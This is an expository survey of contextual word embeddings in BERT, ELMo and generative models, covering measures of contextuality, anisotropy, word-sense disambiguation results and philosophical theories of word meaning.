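The matrices start out random, so at first the mixing is meaningless. BERT learns useful ones by predicting missing words. Devlin and colleagues trained it on about 3.3 billion words from Wikipedia and a collection of books. Their program chose 15 per cent of the word pieces at random and usually replaced each chosen piece with a blank marker. The encoder had to predict the original piece.

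To make a prediction, the program compares the final vector at the blank with a stored vector for each piece in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with softmax. The loss for one blank is

L = −log P(correct piece | final vector at the blank)

Training adjusts the whole encoder to reduce the average loss over the chosen pieces. The marker has the same input vector whatever word it replaces, so the only evidence about the missing word is in the rest of the text. Suppose "bank" makes up one word in 10,000. An encoder that predicted words from overall frequency alone would have a loss of 9.2 whenever "bank" was the answer. One that used "The swimmer sat on the river" to give "bank" a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.7. Training therefore favours matrices that carry relevant information from the context to the marker's position.

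Training to predict missing words also shapes the vectors of the visible words. In "The swimmer sat on the ___ bank", the missing word might be "river" but is unlikely to be "investment". A vector for "bank" that reflects "swimmer" makes that prediction easier. The loss counts only the predictions for the chosen pieces, but every word in the text can contribute to them.

The blanks are necessary because BERT uses the words on both sides of the one it predicts. If the sentence were left intact, the input would contain the answer. Preventing a word from drawing on its own vector wouldn't help, because its neighbours' vectors would take in information about the word in the first layer and pass it back in the second.

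Ordinary text contains no blanks, so the program uses the marker for only 80 per cent of the chosen pieces. It replaces another 10 per cent with random pieces, so that "my dog is hairy" might become "my dog is apple", and leaves the last 10 per cent unchanged. Since any word might be wrong, the encoder has to compute a useful contextual vector for every word, and the unchanged words train it to retain the word that is actually there. Devlin and colleagues tested this mixture on the name-finding task. When they used BERT's vectors without further training, the mixture scored 94.9 and blanks alone scored 94.0. When they trained the whole model further on the task, the gap shrank to 0.5. The mixture helps modestly, and it helps most when people use the vectors as they are, as most studies of word meaning do.

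### ELMo's two passes

ELMo, released several months before BERT, uses both sides of a word without needing blanks. It runs two separate language models over a sentence (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018, *Deep contextualized word representations*). One reads left to right and predicts the next word, and the other reads right to left and predicts the previous one. Both are recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of what they have read. Neither has the word it must predict in its input.

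ELMo builds a starting vector for each word from its letters and passes it through two layers in each direction. At each layer, it joins the left-to-right vector to the right-to-left one. It then combines the three levels, including the starting vector, into a weighted sum:

ELMo = γ (s₀**h**₀ + s₁**h**₁ + s₂**h**₂)

The **h**'s are the vectors from the three levels, and the s's are weights that add up to 1. The number γ scales the result. Users can train the weights and γ for each task, so the same word in the same sentence can have different ELMo vectors for different tasks.

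Peters and colleagues illustrated the result with the word "play". Its nearest neighbours in GloVe included "game", "players" and "football", which mostly reflect the sporting sense. With ELMo, the nearest match to "play" in a sentence about a Broadway play was another theatrical use, and the nearest match to a baseball play was another sporting one. In a broader test, they averaged ELMo's vectors for each sense in a hand-labelled collection of text, then assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the nearest average. This scored 69.0 out of 100, against 65.9 for always choosing the first sense listed in WordNet. The advantage is small partly because the first listed sense is often correct.

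ELMo runs its left-to-right and right-to-left passes separately, then joins their vectors. In "The deposit left the bank muddy", the left-to-right pass reaches "bank" after "deposit", which suggests money, but before "muddy", which shows that the deposit was probably silt. The right-to-left pass reaches "bank" after "muddy" but before "deposit". The joined vector contains evidence from both sides, but neither pass can use "muddy" to revise "deposit" before using "deposit" to interpret "bank". BERT can, because its first layer can revise "deposit" using "muddy", and its second can revise "bank" using the new vector for "deposit".

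### Generative models and the words that come later

Most generative models work left to right, a design that *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes as dominant among large language models. This takes one change to self-attention, which is to set the score of every later word to minus infinity before applying softmax. Since e^(−∞) is 0, those words get no weight. The model trains by predicting the next word at every position, which would be trivial if it could attend to later words.

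A left-to-right model gives a word the same vector in two texts that are identical up to and including that word. In "She went to the bank to deposit a cheque" and "She went to the bank to watch the otters", for example, the vectors for "bank" are identical at every layer. For this pair, the model's vector for "bank" separates the two senses no better than word2vec's does. A larger model or more training wouldn't change that, because the words that distinguish the senses come after "bank" and aren't used to calculate its vector.

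Jurafsky and Martin give a similar example with a pronoun. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but if the last word is "wide", "it" means the road. A left-to-right model computes the vector for "it" from only the words up to that point, so the vector is the same for both endings and might contain something of both the chicken and the road. BERT can compute a different vector for each ending.

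The model can still interpret the sentence correctly. When it reaches "cheque" or "otters", it can draw on "bank" and all the other earlier words, so it can combine the clues at that later position. But the vector at "bank" is a less useful record of what "bank" means there. The highest layers of a generative model add a second complication. Jurafsky and Martin note that the vector at a word in these layers usually represents the following word, because the model's final purpose is to predict that word.

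Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) observed this disadvantage in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*. They trained small classifiers on five-word sentences to identify a property of one word, such as whether the object of the verb was a living thing, from the vector of any word in the sentence. The classifiers did well with any word's vector from BERT, but with a version of Meta's generative model Llama they had severe difficulty when the vector came from a word before the one in question.

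Devlin and colleagues measured the effect on practical tasks by training a left-to-right version of BERT on the same data. The table compares it with a two-sided version. Neither version was trained on BERT's usual additional task of judging whether one passage follows another.

| Task | Both sides | Left side only |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from or contradict another? | 83.9 | 82.1 |
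| Does a sentence answer a question? | 84.9 | 84.3 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Is a film review positive? | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| Where in a passage is the answer to a question? | 87.9 | 77.8 |

The left-to-right version did worse on every task. The gap was large for finding an answer in a passage, which depends on the vectors of individual words, and negligible for film reviews. The missing context may not fully explain these gaps, because one version was also trained to fill in blanks and the other to predict the next word.

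A one-sided vector is sometimes about as good for studying meaning. Feng and colleagues also tried to predict people's ratings of how concrete a word was in a sentence and how strongly it involved senses such as sight and hearing. Llama's vectors did about as well as BERT's. For many words, the earlier context and the word itself evidently supply enough information.

Several methods give generative models access to the later words. The simplest, which Feng and colleagues call echo embeddings, feeds in the text twice and takes the vectors from the second copy. The second "bank" comes after the first "cheque", so its vector can include information from that word. Another method removes the restriction on self-attention and trains the model a little more. In Feng and colleagues' tests, this improved the representation of later words but weakened that of earlier ones. Further training that pulled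 the vectors of matching texts together and pushed others apart largely reversed this weakening. *Causal2Vec* (2025) keeps the restriction, on the grounds that removing it creates a mismatch with the model's original training. It uses a small two-sided encoder to summarize the text as a single vector, then adds that vector to the generative model's input.

### Context means surrounding text

In all these models, "context" means the text in the input. It doesn't include who is speaking, to whom, where or why, unless that information is in the text. If an angler and a bank clerk each send the message "Meet me at the bank", BERT computes the same vector for "bank" both times.

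Philosophers of language often use "context" more broadly. Grindrod discusses the sentence "The leaves are green", said of a plant whose brown leaves someone has painted green. It might be true if the listener wants something green for a photograph, and false if the listener is a botanist. Similarly, "Stokes is ready" might be true if it means ready for a party and false if it means ready for parenthood. An encoder given only these sentences cannot tell the occasions apart, but it could if the surrounding text mentioned the photograph or the party.

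A word's contextual vector depends on how much text a researcher gives the encoder. If an article mentions a river in one sentence and "the bank" in the next, an encoder that receives only the second sentence cannot use the mention of the river to distinguish a riverbank from a financial bank.

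## How much a contextual vector depends on context

A contextual encoder computes a new vector for "mouse" in every sentence, but those vectors could be nearly identical or very different. According to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab, BERT might in effect have one vector for the rodent and one for the device, or a different vector for every use. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) proposed three measures of how much vectors depend on context, and many later studies use them.

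### Three measures

The first measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between a word's vectors in different contexts. If **v**₁ to **v**ₙ are the vectors for word w in n contexts, all from the same layer, then

SelfSim(w) = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} cos(**v**_j, **v**_k)

A static embedding has a self-similarity of 1, and the score falls as context changes the vector more. In the toy example of self-attention, the riverside and lender uses of "bank" had a cosine of 0.72, which is also the self-similarity over those two uses. Over ten uses, nine of them riverside and one lender, it would be 0.94, although the two senses are just as far apart. Self-similarity therefore depends on how often a word occurs in each sense as well as on how different the senses are.

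Intra-sentence similarity compares the different words of one sentence. It is the average cosine between each word's vector and **s̄**, the mean of all n word vectors in the sentence:

IntraSim(s) = (1/n) Σ_i cos(**s̄**, **v**_i)

Intra-sentence similarity helps to show how context changes the vectors. An encoder could make the vectors for "river" and "bank" depend on context by pulling them towards each other, which would raise this similarity. It could also change each vector in its own way and keep them distinct.

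The third measure, maximum explainable variance, estimates how well one fixed vector could stand in for all of a word's contextual ones. Stack the word's vectors into a table with one row per use. The table's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, measure how far the rows extend along a series of directions at right angles to each other, starting with the direction in which they extend furthest. Then

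MEV(w) = σ₁² / Σ_i σ_i²

The value is 1 when all the vectors lie along one line and near 0 when no single direction accounts for much of them.

### Correcting for anisotropy

The meaning of a self-similarity score depends on how similar unrelated words are. In many contextual models, the vectors of all words lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated words have similar vectors. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine of 0, and a self-similarity of 0.95 would mean that context barely changes the word's vector. But if two random words have an average cosine of 0.99, a self-similarity of 0.95 means that two uses of the same word typically differ more than two random words do.

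Ethayarajh therefore subtracts a baseline:

adjusted SelfSim(w) = SelfSim(w) − average cosine of randomly chosen words

The adjusted score is 0.95 in the first case and −0.04 in the second. Intra-sentence similarity has the same baseline. For maximum explainable variance, the baseline is the share of variance that one direction explains across randomly chosen words.

If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the correction limits adjusted self-similarity to 0.01, even for a word whose vector never changes. A score near 0 in such a layer is therefore weak evidence that context matters much. The baseline for intra-sentence similarity doesn't account for each word's vector being part of the mean that it is compared with. If a sentence has ten word vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, each has a cosine of 0.32 with their mean. The baseline for such vectors is 0, so the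 sentence would still score 0.32 after the correction, even though its words are unrelated.

### The 2019 results

Ethayarajh studied ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, a left-to-right generative model that OpenAI released in 2019. He took sentences from a set of public tests of sentence similarity, in which the same words appear in different contexts. The word "dog", for example, appears in a sentence about a panda dog running along a road and in another about a dog with bacon stuck to its back. Ethayarajh left out words that appeared in fewer than five different contexts.

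In all three models, self-similarity generally fell from the lower layers to the higher ones, so vectors in the higher layers depended more on context. Anisotropy generally rose across the same layers. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the last layer's vectors as almost maximally context-specific, but the ceiling on the adjusted score makes that conclusion doubtful.

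The words whose vectors varied most were mainly grammatical. In ELMo, "and", "of", "'s", "the" and "to" had the lowest self-similarity, although dictionaries don't treat them as ambiguous the way they do "bank". Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects its vectors more than its number of senses does, and that the models weren't simply assigning one vector per sense.

The three models also differed in how similar their vectors were for words in the same sentence. In ELMo, these vectors became more similar in the higher layers. In BERT, they mostly became less similar but stayed above the baseline, and in GPT-2 they were about as similar as those of random words. ELMo's and BERT's scores were above 0.20 in all but one layer, but the flaw in the baseline could produce scores of that size in short sentences.

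In the best-known result, after the correction, one fixed direction explained on average less than 5 per cent of the variance in a word's vectors in every layer of every model tested. Ethayarajh concluded that static embeddings would be a poor replacement for contextual ones.

Even so, a single fixed direction for each word can make a good static embedding. Ethayarajh used the first principal component of each word's contextual vectors, the direction that explains the most variance, as a static vector for the word, though the vectors can also be reduced in other ways, such as averaging. The static vectors from BERT's first layer beat both GloVe and fastText on six of nine standard tests of word similarity, analogies and categories. On one set of analogies, they scored 0.236, compared with 0.189 for GloVe and 0.203 for fastText. Higher layers of BERT did worse, and GPT-2 did much worse, scoring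 at most 0.052 on the same analogies.

### What the 5 per cent figure measures

The 5 per cent figure seems to suggest that a word's vectors have almost nothing in common, but other measurements contradict this. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, divided a word's vectors into a fixed part and a varying part:

average squared length = squared length of the mean vector + variance around the mean

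At the sixth layer of BERT, the mean vector accounted for 239.9 of the total of 494.1 for "once" (49 per cent), and variation accounted for the other 254.2. For "winked", the mean accounted for 404.5 of 485.6 (83 per cent), and variation for 81.1. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, like Ethayarajh, found more variation in a word with little meaning of its own, though even "once" had a large fixed part.

The best single direction must account for at least as much of the total as the direction of the mean vector does, so the formula for maximum explainable variance should give at least 49 per cent for "once". Ethayarajh used a slightly different version of BERT and other sentences, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between 49 per cent and the published figure of less than 5. More likely, the published figure describes only the variation that remains after subtracting the word's mean, which is how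 Haket and Daniels explicitly define the measure.

The two versions can give very different results. Suppose that a word's mean accounts for 90 per cent of the total, and the rest is spread evenly over 50 directions. The best single direction explains at least 90 per cent of the total with the mean included, but only 2 per cent of the remainder once the mean is subtracted. A low figure after subtraction shows that the word's vectors vary in many directions, but it doesn't show that they vary a lot or that a fixed vector would summarise them poorly.

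A low figure also doesn't rule out clearly separated senses. Suppose a word has two equally common senses, and its vectors have 768 numbers. The vectors for each sense scatter around a centre with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the two centres are 12 units apart. The variance along the line between the centres is 1 + 6² = 37, and the total variance is 768 + 36 = 804, so the best direction explains only 4.6 per cent of the total. Yet the midpoint is six standard deviations from either centre, so almost no use would be closer to the wrong centre. Ethayarajh's figures rule out a model with exactly one vector per sense, but they are compatible with a cloud of vectors around each sense.

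### A few numbers can dominate the cosine

The dot product in a cosine adds up one term for each of the vector's 768 positions. If the number in one position is very large in every vector, its term can outweigh the other 767 combined. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such positions, which they called rogue dimensions, in the transformers BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and XLNet. In the last layer of XLNet, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that dimension were exactly 180 for every word, two words with nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.99.

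Timkey and van Schijndel sampled 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles and calculated how much each dimension contributed to the average cosine between their vectors. One dimension contributed 88 per cent of it in BERT's eleventh layer, and another contributed over 99 per cent in one layer of XLNet. No dimension of word2vec or GloVe contributed more than about 11 per cent. Removing the five largest contributors from the contextual models reduced the average cosine to 0.25 or less in every layer.

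These dimensions also affect which words appear similar. With one dimension removed from BERT's eleventh layer, the new cosines explained only 5 per cent of the variance in the old ones. Subtracting a single baseline can't correct for this, because it lowers every score equally and leaves their order unchanged.

When Timkey and van Schijndel repeated Ethayarajh's measurements without the five dimensions, words had consistently high self-similarity in all layers of all four models. In GPT-2 and XLNet, two uses of a word had looked no more alike than two random words, but with those dimensions removed they were clearly more alike. Ethayarajh's 2019 study therefore overstated how much context changes a word's vector, at least in the higher layers. Its finding that context changes vectors more in higher layers than in lower ones has better support. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira measured variance instead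 of cosines and found that, in deeper layers, the differences between uses of the same word grew relative to the differences between words. However, their measure, like Ethayarajh's, doesn't exclude rogue dimensions.

Some of the variation has little to do with meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions often had unusual values for full stops and for the first token of a text. In most layers of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two first tokens was above 0.99, whatever the tokens were, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Setting the rogue dimensions to zero had little effect on the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet but more on BERT's.

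Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, traced the large values in BERT and RoBERTa to the position vectors added to the models' input. In BERT, the same dimension held the lowest value in 97 per cent of the vectors. When Luo and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model without position vectors, no such dimension appeared. That model was also far worse at predicting words, so the difference may not be due to the position vectors alone. A simple classifier could also identify a word's position almost perfectly from its vector in the lowest three layers. Two vectors for "dog" may therefore differ partly because the word comes second in one sentence and ninth in the other.

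A simple remedy is to standardize the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each word's vectors, then compared the cosines between pairs of words with people's ratings of their similarity. Standardizing improved the agreement in nearly all layers, and the last layers then did about as well as the middle ones. The last layers already represented word meaning, but the rogue dimensions had obscured it in the cosines.

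### Why the vectors crowd together

Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy. One theory is that training causes it by repeatedly pushing the vectors of rare word pieces in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested models that process text as characters or bytes, few or none of which are rare, and found strong anisotropy there too. They also found it in transformers for speech and in most of those for images, so it isn't specific to language.

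Their explanation is that the queries and keys of self-attention drift along shared directions during training. This makes their dot products larger, which allows a model to put most of its attention weight on a few words. However, the paper's title goes further than its evidence. Self-attention may encourage anisotropy, but it doesn't make it inevitable. At least one of the image transformers had no noticeable anisotropy, and Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the large models in the Pythia family of generative language models also have evenly spread vectors.

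Anisotropy is still common in newer models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports average cosines between random vectors of 0.86 to 0.99 at the layers it examined. The two model families with the strongest transfer were also among the most anisotropic, so anisotropy evidently harms certain measurements more than it harms the models. The pattern across layers can differ from that of 2019. In Llama models, Feng and colleagues found that anisotropy rises suddenly in the second layer and then falls. Single dimensions can also have far larger values than in BERT. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reports some in the thousands.

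Grammar and word frequency may also contribute. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that sentence structure occupies prominent directions in these models. If so, two uses of "run" could have different vectors because one is a noun and the other a verb, and raw cosines could reflect grammar more than meaning. Measuring how much a vector changes therefore doesn't show whether the change reflects meaning.

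### Do the vectors separate word senses?

A more direct test is whether uses of a word with the same sense have more similar vectors than uses with different senses. Luo and colleagues tested this on 5,428 pairs of sentences from the Word-in-Context dataset. Each pair shares a word, and the task is to decide whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. They predicted the same meaning if the cosine between the word's two vectors exceeded a threshold. Always predicting the same meaning is right half the time. Their method was right 67.5 per cent of the time with BERT's vectors and 69.0 per cent with RoBERTa's. Setting the outlying dimensions to zero raised these figures to 68.4 and 69.9 per cent.

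Raw cosines therefore contain some information about senses, but not enough to be reliable. Even these scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best layer and threshold using the same sentences they tested on. The small gain from removing the outliers suggests that position was only a minor part of the problem. Two uses of "bank" in its money sense can still differ in grammar, topic and neighbouring words, all of which affect the cosine.

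The vectors for some words do form visible groups. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira cite work by Kutuzov and colleagues in which ELMo's vectors for "cell" clustered by meaning. Word sense induction, the task of finding such groups without a dictionary, is much harder in general, and a 2026 paper is titled *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*. A clustering program has to estimate the number of senses, and it may group uses by topic or grammar rather than by meaning.

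Training can make the sense information much easier to use. In word sense disambiguation, a program chooses which of a word's dictionary senses fits the sentence. One design, the bi-encoder, computes a vector for the word in its sentence and a vector for each definition, then picks the definition whose vector matches best. The choice depends on comparing vectors, so it directly tests what the word's vector can represent. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, trained a bi-encoder called Glite LENS that chose correctly 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 61.6 per cent on the same test for always choosing each word's most frequent sense.

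As with static vectors, a trained classifier can use information that barely affects cosine similarity. If it can identify a word's sense from a contextual vector, the vector contains evidence of that sense, but the sense isn't necessarily the main difference between the vectors for different uses of the word.

### Where models and people disagree about senses

Large generative models are even better at disambiguation. Philippov and colleagues tested them on 4,861 words in context, with senses from WordNet. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.6 per cent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 95.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9, differences too small to be statistically reliable. The models chose from a list of definitions, which is easier than supplying a sense unaided. Their final answers can also draw on the whole prompt, so the scores are weak evidence about the vector at the word itself.

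Many of the remaining errors involve closely related senses. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", "study" could mean the investigation or the written report of it. The original answer key listed the investigation, but three lexicographers chose the report because the next sentence mentions one. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses into broader ones, the best models scored 98.7 per cent.

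People have trouble with the same distinctions. The three lexicographers independently reviewed 363 items on which models' answers had differed from the answer key, and on 29 of them no sense received a majority. Their agreement on the hard items was 0.537, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Merging related senses raised both their agreement and the models' accuracy under four different groupings. This is consistent with Haber and Poesio's conclusion that the senses of a word range from nearly identical to unrelated. Vectors that form separate clusters for the lender and riverside senses of "bank" but overlap for the two senses of "study" would match human judgment better than vectors that separate both pairs equally sharply.

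Philippov and colleagues corrected 211 answers after this review, all on items that versions of GPT-5.5 had flagged. That could favour language models. But Claude Fable 5, which came out after the flagging, gained 3.3 points from the corrections, close to GPT-5.5's 3.8. Even before the corrections, the best model scored 92.1 per cent.

### Real context, scrambled context and static vectors

Dictionary senses may be too coarse for some differences and too fine for others, so a test that doesn't rely on them is useful. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared 23 generative models with one another. They reasoned that if context changes vectors arbitrarily, the results should differ across separately trained models.

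Hu and colleagues compared the models by their word similarities, because the models' vectors have different lengths and no common axes and so can't be compared number by number. For about 300 words, they calculated the similarity of every pair within each model, then measured how closely one model's table of similarities matched another's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each word appeared in six short prompts. One was neutral ("Thinking of the following concept:", followed by the word), and the others focused on its category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge about it.

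For a second condition, the researchers scrambled the prompts by pooling their words and reassigning them to positions at random. For a third, they compared the language models with word2vec and GloVe. The models matched one another best with real context, and the advantage over scrambled context grew in the deeper layers. A randomly chosen score from the real-context comparisons is higher than a randomly chosen score from any of the other conditions more than 90 per cent of the time.

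The deeper layers therefore use the arrangement of the surrounding words, and different models use it in similar ways. But scrambling destroys both grammar and meaning, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The comparison with static vectors is also hard to interpret. Two large transformers may resemble each other more than either resembles GloVe because of their design and training data, regardless of context.

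Hu and colleagues also measured how each prompt moved a word, by subtracting its vector in the neutral prompt:

shift(w, prompt) = **v**(w, prompt) − **v**(w, neutral prompt)

Across about 1,000 words, no single direction explained more than 15 per cent of the variance in these shifts. But the shifts typically lay 38 to 50 degrees from their average direction, whereas unrelated shifts would lie about 90 degrees from it. A prompt thus seems to move each word partly in a direction shared by all the words and partly in a direction of its own.

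The differences between words were related to meaning, though not strongly. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.41 in size. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less far, with correlations of 0.22 to 0.32. The researchers also used the similarities between shifts in one model to predict the shifts of unseen words in another, and did much better than chance.

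The prompts in these experiments mention a word as something to think about, which ordinary writing rarely does. For a more natural test, Hu and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 40 words, such as "culture", "weight" and "nest", and compared the uses of each word with one another. Most pairs of models agreed closely about which uses were alike, with scores above 0.7 at matching depths, so the variation is unlikely to be mostly random noise. The test doesn't show how much of the agreement concerns the word's meaning, because two passages can also be similar in topic or grammar.

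## Whether a word keeps a fixed meaning inside a contextual model

A contextual encoder's vectors for "bank" differ from sentence to sentence, but they all start from the same vector in the input layer. That vector might represent a standing meaning, which context then adjusts, or it might be little more than a label for the word, with all the meaning coming from later steps. Philosophers of language have long disagreed about whether words have standing meanings for people, and their positions help distinguish these possibilities.

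### Standing meanings and meanings in use

Contextualists believe that what any word contributes to a statement depends partly on the occasion. "The Netherlands is flat" is true if the speaker is comparing countries and false if the comparison is with a snooker table. "She" refers to nobody until the context supplies a person. "Flat" doesn't need context to supply a referent, but listeners still adjust its meaning, which the philosopher François Recanati calls modulation. Radical contextualists add that listeners always have to modulate, because a word's fixed meaning is never the right kind of thing to be part of what somebody says.

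Semantic minimalists believe that every sentence has a literal meaning, which follows from its grammar and the fixed meanings of its words. They agree that people often use a sentence to communicate something other than its literal meaning.

Meaning eliminativists believe that words have no fixed meanings. In one version, a listener who hears "bank" works out what it means this time using only remembered uses of the word. In another, each word comes with a loose collection of memories, mental images and facts about the world, none of which is its meaning.

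### A theory of meaning drawn from the transformer

Grindrod assumes that transformers interpret text and that their contextual vectors represent the interpretation. He then asks which theory of meaning best matches how they arrive at it. His answer, which he calls the transformer theory, mixes contextualism and minimalism.

The contextualist part comes from self-attention, which can change any word's vector in any way it learns during training, even if the input vector has no slot for context to fill. In practice it changes every vector, so modulation always happens.

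The minimalist part comes from the input layer, which has one fixed vector per word. An eliminativist could object that this vector only records the contexts in which the word has appeared. Grindrod replies that contextual vectors are built from the same kind of record, so anyone who denies that the fixed vector is a meaning must also deny that contextual vectors are meanings, which would contradict Grindrod's starting assumption. He also argues that because the two kinds of vector have the same number of entries, there is evidence against the radical contextualist claim that standing meanings have the wrong format. This argument is weak because vectors of the same length in a generative model's highest layers usually represent the next word.

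The contents of the input vectors give Grindrod better support. In BERT's input layer, the nearest neighbours of "horse" are "horses", "dog", "cattle" and "cow". He cites a study of Google's multilingual mT5 models in which a word's nearest neighbours were often its translations. In another experiment he cites, researchers used word2vec vectors as a transformer's input layer and lost no accuracy in classifying documents.

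Grindrod's theory also combines two accounts of words with several related senses. In core-representation accounts, a person stores one meaning for "book" and derives the others from it. In continuous accounts, the uses of "book" are points in a region of a space of meanings, and a person need not store a core. A transformer has both a core, which is the input vector, and an unlimited number of points around it.

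### Objections to the transformer theory

Grindrod himself raises the difficulty that a transformer treats unrelated senses of a word in the same way as related ones. A listener might plausibly derive the physical and literary senses of "book" from one core meaning, but it is much less plausible that anyone derives the musical and geological senses of "rock" that way. BERT still has just one input vector for "rock", and its neighbours include "stone" and "boulder" as well as "pop" and "punk".

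Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, review experiments in which people recognized words with unrelated meanings more slowly than words with related ones. Related senses are also partly separate in the mind. In one memory experiment, people who had seen "wrapping paper" were later worse at recognizing "paper" in "liberal paper" than in "shredded paper". The results of Trott and Bergen's own two experiments best fitted a hybrid theory, in which people have both a continuous space of meanings and distinct senses within it.

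A transformer has no explicit boundaries between senses, but it may still produce something like them. Grindrod cites a study that averaged BERT's vectors for each sense of a word and found that the averages were farther apart when people judged the senses less related. The difference between "rock" and "book" could therefore appear in the later layers, even though each word starts from a single vector.

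Sentences pose a second difficulty. Minimalists need "Birds fly" to have the same literal meaning wherever it occurs, but an encoder gives "birds" and "fly" different vectors when the sentence follows "London is the capital of England" than when it stands alone. Grindrod accepts that the theory provides no obvious constant meaning for a sentence, though researchers may yet find a way to extract one from the vectors.

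His starting assumption, that nearness inside a model corresponds to similarity of meaning, is also open to challenge. HLRS's *LLMs and meaning (again)*, a blog post replying to a related paper by Grindrod, objects that good output doesn't show this. Models' strange errors suggest that the correspondence sometimes fails. This is a fair criticism of any argument based on a chatbot's success, but researchers can test the correspondence directly by comparing cosines with people's judgments of similarity.

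Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, discuss the more general worry that if a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the other words in a model, changing any part of the system changes every meaning in it. Training the model on one more book would slightly alter the meaning of "bank", even if the book never mentioned banks. One possible reply is that two people or models need only similar, not identical, meanings to understand a word alike. Hu and colleagues' finding that separately trained models agree closely makes that reply more credible.

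### Is there a dictionary in the input layer?

The neighbours of "horse" are one hand-picked example, but Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, examined the whole input layer of RoBERTa, a model closely based on BERT. They divided its 50,265 vectors into 200 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places each vector in the group whose average is nearest. They gave the algorithm no information about what the words meant.

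They then read through the clusters and set aside 74, mostly symbols and word fragments. Some of the others reflected grammar or spelling, such as words ending in "-ing". Another 67 clearly grouped words by meaning, including clusters for clothing, family relations, body parts, smells and Halloween figures. Others grouped words by tone, such as informal speech ("yeah", "okay"). Some clusters, such as one of politicians' names, reflect knowledge about the world rather than about language.

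People are good at finding themes in lists, so Grindrod and Grindrod added a statistical test. They took ratings of thousands of words from earlier psychological studies, divided each scale into bands, and asked how likely each cluster's mix of ratings would be if its words were a random sample. For a cluster with m rated words, of which C_i fall in band i, the probability is

P = [m! / (C₁! C₂! …)] × p₁^C₁ × p₂^C₂ × …

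where p_i is the share of all rated words in band i. They counted a cluster as sensitive to a rating if fewer than 5 in 100,000 random samples of the same size had such an improbable mix. One cluster, which included "horrible", "ridiculous" and "disgusting", had 340 words with ratings for pleasantness. About 79 per cent of them scored below 4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 18 per cent of all rated words.

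| Rating | Words rated | Sensitive clusters (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
| Age at which people learn the word | 10,574 | 36 |
| Pleasantness | 8,751 | 27 |
| Resemblance between sound or form and meaning | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |

Seventy-three clusters were sensitive to at least one rating. With 1,000 tests at that threshold, chance would produce a false positive only about once in twenty repetitions of the whole study. The smaller counts are less secure. Two of the six taboo clusters contained just one rated word each, and the resemblance result may reflect the number of syllables instead. A cluster can also be sensitive to a rating without being about it. For example, a cluster of medical terms was sensitive to taboo, probably because it contained words such as "cancer".

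These results rule out the simplest eliminativist view of RoBERTa, that the input vectors are blank labels or contain only information about spelling and grammar. The input layer still isn't much like a dictionary, because it has several entries for "dog", depending on capitalization and whether a space precedes it, and no single entry for a rare word that the model splits into pieces.

The clusters also do not show how RoBERTa uses the information. RoBERTa looks up its starting vectors in a table, then compares its final vectors with the same table to predict missing words. Words that fit the same gaps would therefore tend to get similar vectors in the table even if the layers in between made no use of the similarity.

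### Models with meaningless input vectors

Bochkov (2025), in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, tested whether a transformer needs meaningful input vectors. He made a small picture of the letters in each token, turned it into a vector, and kept that vector fixed during training. These vectors clustered mainly by token length. Even so, a model with 0.5 billion parameters using them learned to predict text about as well as an otherwise identical model with ordinary, trainable input vectors. With random pixels instead of letters, a smaller model still learned, but took 5 to 10 times as long.

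Bochkov concluded that meaning comes from the layers above the input, and that storing it in the input vectors may do harm. On MMLU, a test with four options per question, the model with fixed pictures scored 22.3 per cent and the ordinary one 11.4, but both scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence of harm. The similar training curves do suggest, however, that a small transformer can manage without meaningful input vectors.

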